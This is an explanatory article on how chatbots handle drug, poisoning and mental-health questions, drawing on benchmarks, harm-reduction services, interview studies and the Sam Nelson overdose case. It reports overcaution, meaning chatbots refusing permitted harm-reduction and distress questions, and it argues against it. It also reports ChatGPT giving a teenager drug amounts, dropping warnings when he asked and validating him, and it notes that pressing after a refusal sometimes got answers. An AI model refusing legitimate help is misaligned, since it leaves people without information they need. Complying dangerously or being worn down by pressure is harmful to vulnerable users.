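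Published tests of chatbots don't answer this question. In *Assessing the Performance of ChatGPT in Medical Toxicology Through Simulated Case Scenarios*, Altundağ, Korkut and colleagues report that GPT-4o passed nine of ten simulated cases, and they suggest that ChatGPT could become a "next-generation poison information center". In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, West, Edwards and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five first-aid cases, including an opioid overdose, three times each. Both models got full marks for diagnosis and for how urgently the patient needed care, but GPT-4o's first-aid advice scored 1.5 out of 2. In May 2026, *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* still called diagnostic performance in toxicology "largely untested", and its own test used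 25 complex or rare cases.

Written cases include the facts the model needs, but a poison centre specialist on the phone has to get them from a frightened caller who may not know which bottle the child opened. The most useful test would start with an incomplete message and check whether the chatbot asks for the age, weight and amount, and then gives the same advice as the poison centre. The 800 cases that Chary and colleagues used would be a good starting point.

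### The case for answering people who use drugs

Poison specialists usually hear from people after they have taken something, but people who use drugs often want advice beforehand, and many have nobody to ask. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *HRIPBench* that stigma and the fear of prosecution push drug users away from clinics and towards the internet. Official websites can't respond to a person's circumstances, and volunteers on drug users' forums may not be available when someone asks a question.

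In the San Francisco AIDS Foundation's *Why won't AI give safer use tips for GHB?*, Jeremy Prillwitz, a drug and alcohol counsellor who works mainly with gay and queer clients, describes asking an AI tool how to use GHB more safely. GHB is a sedative that some people take at parties or during sex. The tool replied that giving such information "would be unsafe" because the drug is dangerous.

The danger is exactly Prillwitz's reason for answering. With GHB, the difference between the effect people want and unconsciousness is much smaller than with alcohol, so a person who guesses is at more risk than one who knows. Prillwitz then gives the advice the tool withheld. Some of it concerns amounts, but a good deal doesn't:

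- Don't combine GHB with alcohol, opioids or other sedatives.
- Treat an unresponsive person as an emergency, call for help and lay them on their side.
- After long, heavy daily use, get medical help to stop, because withdrawal can be severe.

Refusing any of that is hard to justify, since even an assistant that can't discuss amounts could have given all three. This is one counsellor's report of one question to an unnamed tool, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen, but they were common in 2023. Giorgi, Isman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating generative AI responses to real-world drug-related questions*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 on their default settings typically didn't answer questions about drugs, especially illegal ones. The researchers had to write special instructions before they could study the answers.

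The argument for harm reduction is that people who are refused advice will often take the drug anyway and guess, so the refusal removes a chance to make that safer. Someone who asks how to use a drug more safely has often already decided to take it, and may have it with them. Others are undecided, and a refusal works if they then give up the idea. A curious sixteen-year-old could read a calm, practical answer as permission, and no chatbot can reliably tell who is typing.

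A second difficulty, which applies even to determined users, is that a dose on a website refers to a known quantity of a known substance, whereas a pill from a dealer may be stronger than expected or contain something else. An answer can therefore match the best source available and still be wrong for that pill. This problem affects advice about amounts much more than advice about combinations, warning signs and emergencies.

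Even experts can overlook faults in the answers. Giorgi and colleagues collected 75 questions from recovery forums on Reddit and had seven clinicians rate the two models' 150 answers without telling them that a machine had written them. The clinicians rated the answers highly, but a counsellor who then checked the facts found some that disregarded suicidal thoughts, gave wrong emergency helplines or endorsed detoxing at home in unsafe circumstances. The clinicians hadn't been asked to check facts, and evidently didn't do so when the answers were fluent and sympathetic. GPT-4's advice also changed when the researchers reworded a question.

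### What HRIPBench counts as an answer

Wang and colleagues built HRIPBench to measure both failure to answer and wrong answers. It has 2,160 questions drawn from four sources: DrugScience, an independent scientific body; Talk to Frank, the British government's drug information service; Drugs and Me, a site by health professionals and researchers; and TripSit, a community project with a chart of drug interactions. An AI model extracted most of the questions and answers from the text, along with the sentences that supported them.

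- 1,638 questions need a yes or no, for example whether it is safe to drive after taking a particular drug.
- 372 need a figure. Of these, 123 are about doses, 176 about timing and 73 about purity.
- 150 ask how risky it is to combine two drugs.

Eleven models answered every question twice, first from their own knowledge and then with three relevant passages retrieved from the same four sources. The response rate is the share of questions that got a valid answer in the required form. The researchers scored accuracy differently for each type of question. For yes-or-no questions, they checked only the yes or no. For figures, they extracted the number and unit and counted the answer as correct if it fell within a margin of error of 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%, scoring each margin separately. For combinations, they compared the model's risk level with TripSit's.

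Without the documents, ten of the eleven models answered more than 95% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 answered all but one. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered nearly every question about safety and combinations, but only 33.3% of those that needed a number. With the documents, that share fell to 6.2%. Most of its non-answers were blank.

A refusal to give doses can explain only part of this result. Gemma left 248 of the 372 questions unanswered, but only 123 questions were about doses, so at least 125 of the unanswered questions concerned timing or purity. With the documents, by the same calculation, it left at least 226 of the 249 timing and purity questions unanswered. One of the timing questions is how quickly nicotine reaches the brain when a person smokes it. If caution caused these failures, it applied to nearly any figure connected with a drug.

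Gemma's failure to answer may not have been due to caution. The researchers ran Gemma on their own machines, so a cloud supplier's filter can't have removed the text. They suggest that either safety training or the added documents could disrupt a model's answers, but they didn't separate the two effects. Other models clearly failed for reasons other than caution. On questions about drug combinations, the medical model OpenBio went from answering 82.7% to answering none once it had the documents, because it printed only a placeholder where a source should have been. GPT-4.1's response rate dropped to 93.3% on the same questions, which the researchers blame on failures to follow the instructions, such as rewording the risk levels. A low response rate in HRIPBench therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model often refused to answer.

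A high answer rate can also be misleading. OpenBio answered 100% of the yes-or-no questions, but mostly with "no". Its accuracy was 59.0%, while always answering "no" would have scored about 52%. If a model tells users that nothing is safe, they learn about as much as they would from a refusal.

### Good documents and missing answers

GPT-4.1's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose from 88.0% to 93.0% when it had the documents. The improvement came from fewer wrong "no" answers, based on counts worked out from the published scores. About 789 of the 1,638 questions have "yes" as the right answer. GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "no" to about 174 of these without the documents and about 92 with them. It wrongly answered "yes" to about 23 of the other questions in both cases.

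In the paper's examples, "yes" means that something is safe. If that holds for most of the questions, the documents nearly halved the number of overly cautious answers from GPT-4.1 but did not reduce the overly permissive ones, which are much rarer but are the ones that can put someone in hospital.

The documents also reduced the number of questions some models answered. Wang and colleagues list accuracy and response rate separately, and accuracy evidently covers only the questions a model answered. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions answered correctly, which is what matters to the person asking. The table shows results for the yes-or-no questions before and after the documents were added.

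| Model | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 100% | 88.0% → 93.0% | 88.0% → 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 99.9% → 98.5% | 88.0% → 95.3% | 87.9% → 93.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.9% → 83.8% | 83.4% → 83.1% | 83.3% → 69.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 96.3% → 49.4% | 81.7% → 87.4% | 78.7% → 43.2% |

Qwen is the clearest case. The documents raised its accuracy by almost six points but cut its correct answers nearly in half. A developer who adds a library of trusted sources to an assistant has to measure both rates again, because the sources can reduce wrong answers while increasing missing ones.

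The models did worst on questions that asked for figures. Their accuracy was often below 60%, even with the wider margins of error, and the documents helped but not enough. The researchers recognise that using a single margin for all figures is crude. A 50% error could be fatal in a dose of something like GHB but only a nuisance in an estimate of how long withdrawal lasts. Some sources also give only a lower limit or a range. In one of the paper's examples of a dangerous answer, o3-mini recommended more than the figure in the source, but that figure was a minimum, so the answer was technically consistent with it. The paper is surely right that the answer was bad, but it's less clear that comparing numbers is the way to find such answers.

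Most models tended to overstate the risk of drug combinations, but the cases where they understated it are more worrying. TripSit marks one pair of drugs as dangerous because a person who passes out may choke on vomit. o4-mini rated the pair low-risk under careful medical supervision, which people at a party don't have. With the documents, models no longer understated the risk by two or more levels, but they understated it by one level more often than before.

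These results probably overstate how much the documents help, because the questions came from the same four sources. Real users will ask about a drug that appeared last month, or about taking two drugs on top of a prescription, and the library may have nothing on it. The response rates may also be too high, because the researchers told each model that its task was to answer questions about harm reduction or drug combinations and specified the answer format, whereas Prillwitz asked without such instructions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well handle numbers better.

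### Drugbot, a service with its own library

Drugbot uses the same idea, a language model tied to chosen sources, in a service for the public. Substancy, a company founded by Ivan Ezquerra-Romano, developed it, and the British drug treatment charity Cranstoun runs it. The service is free, for adults only, and designed for the UK.

According to TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?*, Drugbot works like a decision tree of AI models. One model identifies the type of question, such as one about doses or ways of taking a drug, and passes it on to be answered from the library for that subject. The sources include DrugScience and Drugs and Me, which HRIPBench also used, and the Scottish charity Crew 2000, PsychonautWiki and Wikipedia. The last two are crowdsourced, so "curated" here means that somebody chose the sources, not that an expert wrote every page. Cranstoun and Substancy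 have also written material to fill gaps.

*Screen time*, a Drink and Drugs News article by four people who work on Drugbot, opens at a concert, where a woman who has taken cocaine asks Drugbot whether she can also take an ecstasy pill. Drugbot tells her that the safest choice is not to take it, then explains how to lower the risk if she does. She follows some of the advice and ignores the rest, which seems realistic for harm reduction. When a reporter for TalkingDrugs asked about injecting, coming off heroin and mental health, Drugbot gave initial advice each time and recommended organisations to contact. It suggested the emergency services for trouble breathing.

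Many drugs are less harmful when swallowed than when injected. Drugbot wrongly applied this pattern to steroids because it had no information about what swallowed steroids do to the liver. The Drugbot team then made it refuse every question about steroids and similar drugs until it had better sources and had passed thorough testing.

That is over-blocking, and for a while it will have turned away people with reasonable questions. But it differs from the refusal Prillwitz got in almost every important way. The team blocked one group of drugs because of a specific error, knew what would fix it, and planned to lift the block afterwards. A charity that depends on a general-purpose filter can't tune it like that.

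A drug service can also have information that general models lack. The team plans to connect Drugbot to WEDINOS, a Welsh service that tests drugs people send in. If a sample sold in one town as a particular stimulant turns out to be a different one, others nearby who ask about that stimulant will get a warning. This would partly solve the problem of giving someone the correct dose for a drug when their pill contains a different one.

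Australia and Argentina have similar services. The Australian service, the Alcohol and Drug Foundation's dib, answers only from the foundation's own website. Drug clinicians and people with experience of drug use tested it. Toxibot, from the Argentinian Association of Harm Reduction, works through WhatsApp and reached about 30,000 people in its first year. It gives out results from drug checking at parties and can pass questions to a version of ChatGPT adapted for harm reduction. The association warns that it doesn't control ChatGPT's replies and that this feature is experimental.

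### How good Drugbot's answers are

The team reports that Drugbot has answered more than 20,000 messages in ten months and now gets about 100 a day. TalkingDrugs also gives the figure of 20,000, but says these messages were used to test the service. The team's account of what it counted is probably more reliable, so the figure is probably a measure of public demand rather than evidence of unusually thorough testing.

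Before the launch, Cranstoun had experts in drug use and harm reduction criticise Drugbot's answers. Now a panel of harm reduction experts rates anonymous conversations against criteria, and the team uses the scores and comments to plan changes. The team calls the transcripts it has reviewed very encouraging and says errors are "few and far between". It hasn't published the scores, the criteria or the number of conversations the panel has read, and it acknowledges that it can't read every conversation.

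The number of replies the panel reads matters more when errors are rare. If it read 300 replies chosen at random and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%, by a standard rule of thumb. At 100 messages a day, that would be about one dangerous reply a day. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 1,000, the panel would have to read about 3,000 replies and find none dangerous. It could reach that assurance with fewer replies by concentrating on doses and drug combinations, where HRIPBench suggests the worst mistakes will be.

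The team also counts uses of a feature that finds local services, and recorded 735 between August and the time of the article. Some of those people may have got help they would otherwise have missed, but nobody has reported how many contacted a service. Nobody has published evidence on whether users take fewer risks after reading an answer, either.

*AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities* (Wang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at St Andrews by HRIPBench's lead author, comes closer to evaluating this sort of tool, though it does not evaluate Drugbot. Wang built a prototype that gives harm reduction information and had it tested with benchmarks and expert reviews. Moderators of online drug communities found it more effective than the automated tools already on Reddit. Wang nevertheless concludes that such systems need clear limits and structured human oversight.

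An independent group could already test Drugbot and an ordinary chatbot on HRIPBench's questions, counting refusals, wrong answers and dangerously wrong answers separately. It would need to add questions from outside Drugbot's library, since the library includes two of the benchmark's four sources. Until someone runs such a test, the case for Drugbot rests on its sensible design and its makers' account of how the service is going.

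## What users and clinicians say about refusals in distress

Evidence about what people in distress do after a refusal is almost as scarce as evidence about what Drugbot's users do after an answer. Benchmarks cover only the chatbot's reply, so researchers have to ask people what happens next. So far they have asked small groups, nearly all in the United States.

Tang and colleagues did the most detailed of these studies. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Many of the users' stories are painful, but the ratings are more mixed.

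### Ratings close to neutral

The survey participants read short descriptions of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. On average, professionals rated the refusals almost neutral (4.07) and users rated them slightly harmful (3.64). The paper reports no significance test for this difference. If each participant counts as one rating, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about four times in ten.

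The ratings averaged near the middle but varied a lot within both groups, so some people must have found certain refusals quite harmful and others quite helpful.

Users and clinicians together rated the long-term effects of refusals (4.07) more favorably than the short-term effects (3.49). The long-term ratings were mostly guesses about how somebody in a story would feel days, weeks or months later, so they are weak evidence that refusals hurt at first but then do no harm, or even some good. Only 13 of the 32 users had ever received a refusal when looking for support.

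Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and news sites for accounts of chatbots refusing people, found 18 usable cases among 2,791 results, and condensed them into seven scenarios. The stories were mostly negative because, as the researchers acknowledge, people seldom go online to report a refusal that helped them. This bias should have lowered the professionals' ratings, so it is more surprising that their average was still at the midpoint.

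### Expecting a friend

The researchers used the interviews to divide a refusal into five stages, the first of which comes before the chatbot refuses. One man, who used ChatGPT for company and therapy, began to think of it as a friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing about other people's wonderful conversations. He was furious when it wouldn't discuss something, because he felt friends talk about everything. Another man thought of the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to take his side in an online quarrel.

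The professionals worried more about what people expect from a chatbot than about its refusals. One pointed out that it took a long time, and cases of professionals abusing patients, to establish the limits of the relationship between patient and clinician. A chatbot has no such agreed role and may serve the same person as doctor, partner and financial adviser.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a refusal breaks a relationship that the rest of the system's design has encouraged. If they are right, the same refusal should hurt less coming from a drier chatbot that had explained its limits at the start. They didn't compare the two, but doing so would be easy.

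### Misreading what people mean

In the second stage, the chatbot misjudges the request. A man over 65 was chatting about getting older and mentioned that one drink now made him really tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He stopped feeling that it was on his side and began to wonder what might happen to the things he had told it.

That mistake was irritating rather than dangerous, but the stakes are higher for teenagers who injure themselves without wanting to die. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had injured themselves on at least two days in the previous month. One had tried several AI products made for therapy, which would not continue the conversation if self-injury came up. "Sometimes I need to talk about it," the teenager said.

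The study excluded anyone who had a suicide plan and intended to act on it, or who had attempted suicide in the previous three months. A chatbot that responded to these teenagers as if they were about to attempt suicide would therefore usually have been wrong, although self-injury raises the risk of a later attempt. Microsoft's filter puts suicide and self-injury in one category, and the teenagers complained that adults do the same. One had lied on every mental health questionnaire because the forms lump the two together.

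Many of them also avoided the subject with therapists, who might have to tell their parents. For some, a chatbot was one of the few places left to talk, so being cut off there could matter a good deal. Ramirez and colleagues write that participants frequently described conversations being cut short, but they quote only one direct account and don't say how many participants described this. They also didn't ask about AI in roughly the first third of the interviews.

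Talking about self-injury doesn't always help people who do it. Some of the teenagers had visited online communities where members discussed self-injury, and found that this helped for an evening but made things worse over time. A chatbot that discusses it with them every night might have the same effect. This is a reason to consider how the chatbot should talk, and perhaps for how long, but not a reason to end the conversation at the first mention of self-injury.

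### Shame and camouflage

The third stage is the wording of the refusal. A woman with a disability who talks to chatbots for company felt ashamed the first time one told her that it couldn't discuss something. She found gentler refusals, which changed the subject in the middle of a sympathetic paragraph, no better. She learned to recognise the stock phrases and felt that they polluted the voice that was meant to support her. She came to prefer blunt refusals because she at least knew what was happening.

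*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm". It argues that a sudden switch from warmth to a script can feel like rejection, and that the resulting distress may increase the physical danger the refusal was meant to prevent. One of the professionals interviewed by Tang and colleagues similarly thought that a hopeless person may conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

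Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the language of the refusals. About 40% of the refusals on suicide and self-harm had a "negative stance", meaning they explicitly presented the request, or the intention behind it, as wrong. That was the lowest rate for any group of topics, and these refusals also contained the most empathy and the most apologies. The researchers still find 40% worrying, because people with suicidal thoughts often already feel ashamed and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

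The 40% figure comes from requests that a model ought to refuse, so it doesn't mean that this share of people who confide in a chatbot get a reproach. In DistressBench, the median model hardly ever moralised. The negative label also covers anything from calling a request "harmful" to calling it unethical. Some people in crisis do ask for dangerous information, though, and a reproach may hurt them more than it would most people.

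Across all topics, 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, while about 7% cited the model's rules or limited abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Li and colleagues don't know whether the companies intended this change, and they didn't test how any of the wordings affected users.

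### A number that nobody rang

Refusals often end with a referral, the fourth stage, where users' circumstances mattered a great deal. The man who had been furious with ChatGPT lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. He later decided it had been right to send him to get help, and wished he had listened sooner.

The woman with a disability had called the 988 helpline before and felt that its check on her location invaded her privacy. She also feared that a call could bring the police to her door. Tang and colleagues note that American hotlines can start an emergency intervention, sometimes involving the police, without the caller's consent when danger seems imminent. The woman found suggestions such as taking a walk outside worse than useless because they ignored her disability.

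In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 experts and collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person became increasingly frustrated by the repeated referrals, didn't call, and went to sleep.

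This finding doesn't show that helplines are useless. Research cited in the paper finds that they reduce immediate risk for people who call. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the chatbot. Others were dealing with a bereavement, a partner's infidelity or worsening depression. Ajmani and colleagues also don't report how many people a chatbot had referred to a helpline, so "none of 53" is not an uptake rate.

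The accounts explain why people hesitate to turn to another person. About a third said they had no access to a professional or a friend at the time, a third feared being judged, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. Telling them to ring a stranger solves the first problem but not the other two. A teenager in the self-injury study found ChatGPT "more personable than the 988 helpline", and another was disappointed to be told, at a very bad moment, to confide in a friend or keep a journal.

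Of the 53 people, 79% were satisfied with what the chatbot did, and 60% then did something clinicians would encourage: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. These figures probably make chatbots look better than they are, because the researchers recruited people who already used AI in a crisis and relied on participants' memories. They also had no comparison group, so they can't tell how many would have rung a friend anyway.

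Even people who run helplines think that giving out a helpline number is not enough. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message counselling service, call a referral the bare minimum because it leaves a suicidal young person to take the next step alone. They found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend.

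Chatbots also differ in how they respond when a user declines a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots in which the user turned down a referral up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept recommending it through all ten. In 27.4% of the conversations, the chatbot was still making a referral after the tenth refusal. A chatbot can stop making referrals and still check on the user. In one example, Claude Opus 5 dropped the crisis lines when the user declined them but asked about the user's safety in the same reply.

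Ten repetitions are likely to frustrate more users, like the one who went to bed. But a chatbot that gives up at once misses a chance to change someone's mind. Zuromski and colleagues cite research from outside chatbots in which people became more likely to use a service after someone gently questioned their reluctance and gave them information about whatever was putting them off.

### What happens afterwards

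In the final stage, the user interprets the refusal. The man who had wanted help with an online quarrel told himself that it was just a machine trying to be safe. He accepted this but still felt that nobody could help him. Another user gave up on ChatGPT and switched to Gemini, which offered some guidance.

Moving to another chatbot could be harmless or even helpful, but it could also leave a person in danger with weaker safeguards. The first company would see only that its chatbot refused and the conversation ended, so it could not tell this outcome from a success.

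Human therapists upset people too. One professional described clients who felt betrayed after a therapist called the police about a suicide risk, and said they would never disclose anything again. A therapist can usually see the client again and try to rebuild trust. Chatbots rarely revisit a refusal, and in these accounts users had to get over it on their own.

### Why many therapists would still refuse

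The professionals in the refusal study heard these complaints and still generally supported referring people to human care. One cited the principle of doing no harm, and argued that deferring to a human is best because nobody can predict what the AI will write and a vulnerable person might misread any reply, including a referral. Another said AI can't read a person's mood the way a trained person in the same room can.

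Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, found stronger opposition among 17 licensed therapists, who read how ChatGPT, Pi and Replika had answered two scripted users, one of whom became suicidal. Most then said chatbots should treat suicidal thoughts, abuse and thoughts of killing someone as off limits. One thought it unethical to leave a human out of such a conversation.

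The chatbots' replies gave good reason for alarm. Pi told the suicidal user "please don't do that", and Replika said there were many reasons to stick around. Of the seven chatbots the researchers tested, only three gave a specific number to call, and two of those gave it late. These were the May 2024 versions, however, and later models handle explicit statements of suicidal intent much better.

One therapist felt that someone who tells ChatGPT they are thinking of killing themselves ought to get a decent answer, but that a wrong one could be catastrophic. The therapist then asked how a chatbot should respond if the subject is off limits. This is the weak point in the majority's position, because the chatbot has to say something once the person has raised the subject.

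A chatbot that isn't allowed to discuss suicide also can't address most of the therapists' other criticisms. They complained that the chatbots didn't ask about plans, means or earlier attempts, and weren't firm enough. In their own replies to the scripts, the therapists asked for more detail about twice as often as the chatbots did (6.6 times against 3.4) and made fewer than half as many suggestions. One said a therapist would stay on the phone until the person had reached emergency help.

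The therapists were comparing chatbots with a good therapist, which is natural given their work. But a clinician interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues pointed out that crises also happen outside office hours. At two in the morning, the alternative to a mediocre chatbot may be a helpline, which some people won't call, or nobody. The case for refusal is strongest if it leads people to human help, and there is very little evidence on how often it does.

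### Asking before refusing

Users and professionals in the refusal study agreed that a chatbot should ask what the person means before it refuses. The man who had mentioned his drinking would have been content with a short check that the chatbot had understood him. One professional could see why a chatbot would disengage when asked where to find methamphetamine, but said a clinician would ask what the person hoped to get from the drug. The answer might reveal a problem with housing rather than with drugs.

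People can lie when a chatbot questions them, and Zuromski and colleagues describe tests in which chatbots accepted innocent explanations too readily. It would be safer for a chatbot to use the person's answer to adjust the support it offers, but not to decide whether to give dangerous details. A teenager who wants to talk about self-injury doesn't need information about methods, so the chatbot can accept their answer without revealing any.

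Researchers could test this with conversations in which clinicians play users whose intentions are known in advance. Half the chatbots would ask a question before deciding whether to help, and half would decide at once. Asking is worthwhile if it helps more of the harmless users without giving more of the dangerous ones what they want. The researchers would also have to count the people who leave when a chatbot questions them, since the man who felt watched might well have been one of them.

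The professionals would go further and grade the danger. One said the usual practice with suicidal thoughts is to ask in turn whether the person has a plan, whether they have the means to carry it out and whether they have tried before, and to become more concerned with each yes. A scale from one to five can then show how close the person is to acting. A chatbot could use the answers to decide whether to continue the conversation, suggest a call in the morning or urge the person to get emergency help now.

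English guidance advises against using risk grades to predict suicide, and the same caution applies to chatbots. A chatbot could reasonably act faster when it grades someone as high risk, but it should keep checking for signs of risk when the grade is low. A test should compare the chatbot's grades with clinicians' grades for the same conversations, and separately check how it responds to the people it grades lowest.

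These questions also collect very sensitive information. Ajmani and colleagues warn that a conversation about a crisis produces more data than an immediate refusal, and that some countries still punish suicidal acts. They want companies to keep as little of this data as possible and not to train models on it.

### Refusing without blame

Users wanted a refusal to attribute the limit to the system. The woman who had felt ashamed liked a message from Replika, a companion chatbot, which apologised and said that it was still learning to talk about the subject. Li and colleagues hardly ever found this kind of reason. The reason also has to be true. If a model could discuss the subject but its developer doesn't allow it, the model isn't "still learning", and regular users will probably work that out. Another user suggested a more honest reason, which is that the AI makes mistakes and doesn't want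 the person to get hurt by one.

The same woman proposed a "listening mode", in which the chatbot explains that it isn't reliable on this subject but lets the user go on writing. This keeps the chatbot from saying anything dangerous without shutting the person out. It would suit someone who wants to vent, as 44% of the people in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* did, but not someone who is about to act.

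A randomised trial could settle much of the argument about wording. The assistant would refuse every participant the same request and offer the same helpline, but the wording would differ. Researchers could measure shame immediately afterwards, record whether the person kept talking, and check a week later whether they had contacted anybody. It would make sense to begin with people who are not in acute danger and to have a clinician on call. The trial could also use two questions from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns: what they wanted from AI, and how often it helped them achieve that.

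### Referrals that people might use

The professionals suggested offering a choice of referrals, such as a phone line or a text line, because choosing one is a small step towards using it. A chatbot could also find services near the user. Ajmani and colleagues propose "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the person name somebody they could contact and work out what to say. They add that these may not suit someone who needs emergency help immediately.

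One professional wanted the chatbot to check later whether the person had made the call, reasoning that people don't like to disappoint someone they have a relationship with. This might work, but it depends on the kind of attachment that other professionals in the same study found dangerous. Zuromski and colleagues suggest reducing the user's effort instead, with a "warm handoff" that connects them directly to a human counsellor. This would require a plan for when no counsellor is free.

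All of these ideas need to be tested in a large trial that measures whether more people reach help. If, hypothetically, 2% of people contacted a helpline after seeing its number and a better referral doubled this to 4%, a trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No interview study is nearly that large.

The companies could reach that number quickly. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million people at 800 million users a week. Zuromski and colleagues also want to follow high-risk teenagers after a hospital stay, asking them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to, including chatbots. That could show whether teenagers tend to talk to a chatbot before they call for help or instead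 of calling. The companies and the helplines would have to run the referral trial together, because the companies know who clicked on a helpline number and the helplines know who got through.

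## The death of Sam Nelson and the legal pressure for stricter filters

Without such a trial, the fullest public record of what one person did after a refusal comes from the case of Sam Nelson, a Californian student who asked ChatGPT about drugs for 18 months before he died of an overdose at 19. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his conversations to a news site, and his parents later sued OpenAI. Recent lawsuits like theirs, along with state laws, give developers strong reasons to block more.

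### What the chat logs contain

Nelson was 18 when he first asked ChatGPT about a drug, on 19 November 2023. According to SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), he asked how much of a widely sold herbal drug would have a strong effect. He said he didn't want to overdose and couldn't find much information online. ChatGPT apologised, declined to give guidance on using substances and told him to ask a health care professional. Nelson replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

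Nelson kept going back to ChatGPT for help with homework and computer problems, and kept asking about drugs. Eventually it began to answer his drug questions. It gave him specific amounts, helped him plan further drug use, suggested music to listen to while using drugs and told him he had good instincts for harm reduction.

Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to report that he had taken a huge overdose. ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged them to get help. Questions kept coming from the account for about ten hours, and ChatGPT's answers became more relaxed. Nelson described a worrying symptom and asked ChatGPT not to mention the dangers. It mostly complied and told him the symptom was probably temporary. Craig Smollin, the toxicologist who has warned people against asking chatbots about poisoning, told SFGATE that he would have described the dangers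 anyway and said the worry was justified.

Nelson's mother took him to a clinic on 30 May 2025 to start getting treatment. Shortly after midnight on 31 May, he asked ChatGPT whether a second drug would relieve the nausea from the first. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and told him to take the second drug only if he hadn't taken certain other substances. It then suggested an amount and offered more help if he still felt sick. His mother found him that afternoon, and paramedics couldn't revive him.

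The toxicology report showed that Nelson had taken something ChatGPT had told him to avoid. He may also have used a stronger relative of the first drug. The reporting doesn't establish whether he took the amount ChatGPT suggested, or whether he would have lived if it had refused. But Smollin said he would never recommend any amount of the second drug to someone who had taken the first, so ChatGPT's answer was bad advice even with its condition.

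### What his parents allege

Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. They blame decisions the company made about GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), they say ChatGPT was still refusing Nelson's drug questions in April 2024. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the next month, allegedly after squeezing months of safety testing into about a week. In its published guidelines, OpenAI told the model to "inform, not influence" on subjects including drug use. The parents argue that this instruction stopped ChatGPT from trying to talk their son out of anything.

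That may be the main cause, but SFGATE's report contains other possible ones. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT's memory of Nelson's earlier conversations also shaped its replies, and he sometimes got an answer by pressing after a refusal.

These causes would need different fixes. A separate content filter has an advantage over the model's judgement because it checks each message separately, so ten hours of friendly conversation wouldn't weaken it. A filter like Microsoft's might still have missed most of Nelson's conversations, because it has a category for self-harm but none for drugs, and he was trying not to hurt himself.

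Some public claims about the case overstate what the logs show. In *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the family's lawyers says that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". But the logs contain a warning that the combination was dangerous, and PPC Land reports that, according to the family's own complaint, ChatGPT had said earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives in a similar way is how people stop breathing. A more defensible criticism is that ChatGPT warned Nelson and then undid the warning by suggesting an amount.

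OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. In CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the company says it has since updated the version Nelson used and withdrawn it from the public. It also says that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that its current safeguards are designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real-world help. OpenAI declined to answer on the record SFGATE's detailed questions about the conversations.

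### One death, two lessons

Drug educators tend to start with the refusal. Rhana Hashemi, who founded the education group Know Drugs, told Virdi in *When ChatGPT Gives Drug Advice* that the case is a reminder that young people want information to stay safe and look elsewhere when institutions offer only "no use" messages. The logs support the first part. Nelson stated his reason for asking, the refusal gave him no information about warning signs or emergencies, and he went on using drugs. However, nobody knows what he did after he closed the tab, or whether the refusals in the first months deterred him from taking any drugs.

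Nelson's parents start with the chatbot's answers, which he received for about a year without becoming any safer. SFGATE reports that the version he used scored 32% on realistic health conversations in OpenAI's own tests. The chatbot's tone was probably as harmful as the facts it gave. Joshua White, who founded a support line for people taking psychedelics, told Virdi that chatbots validate users endlessly and that validation is sometimes dangerous.

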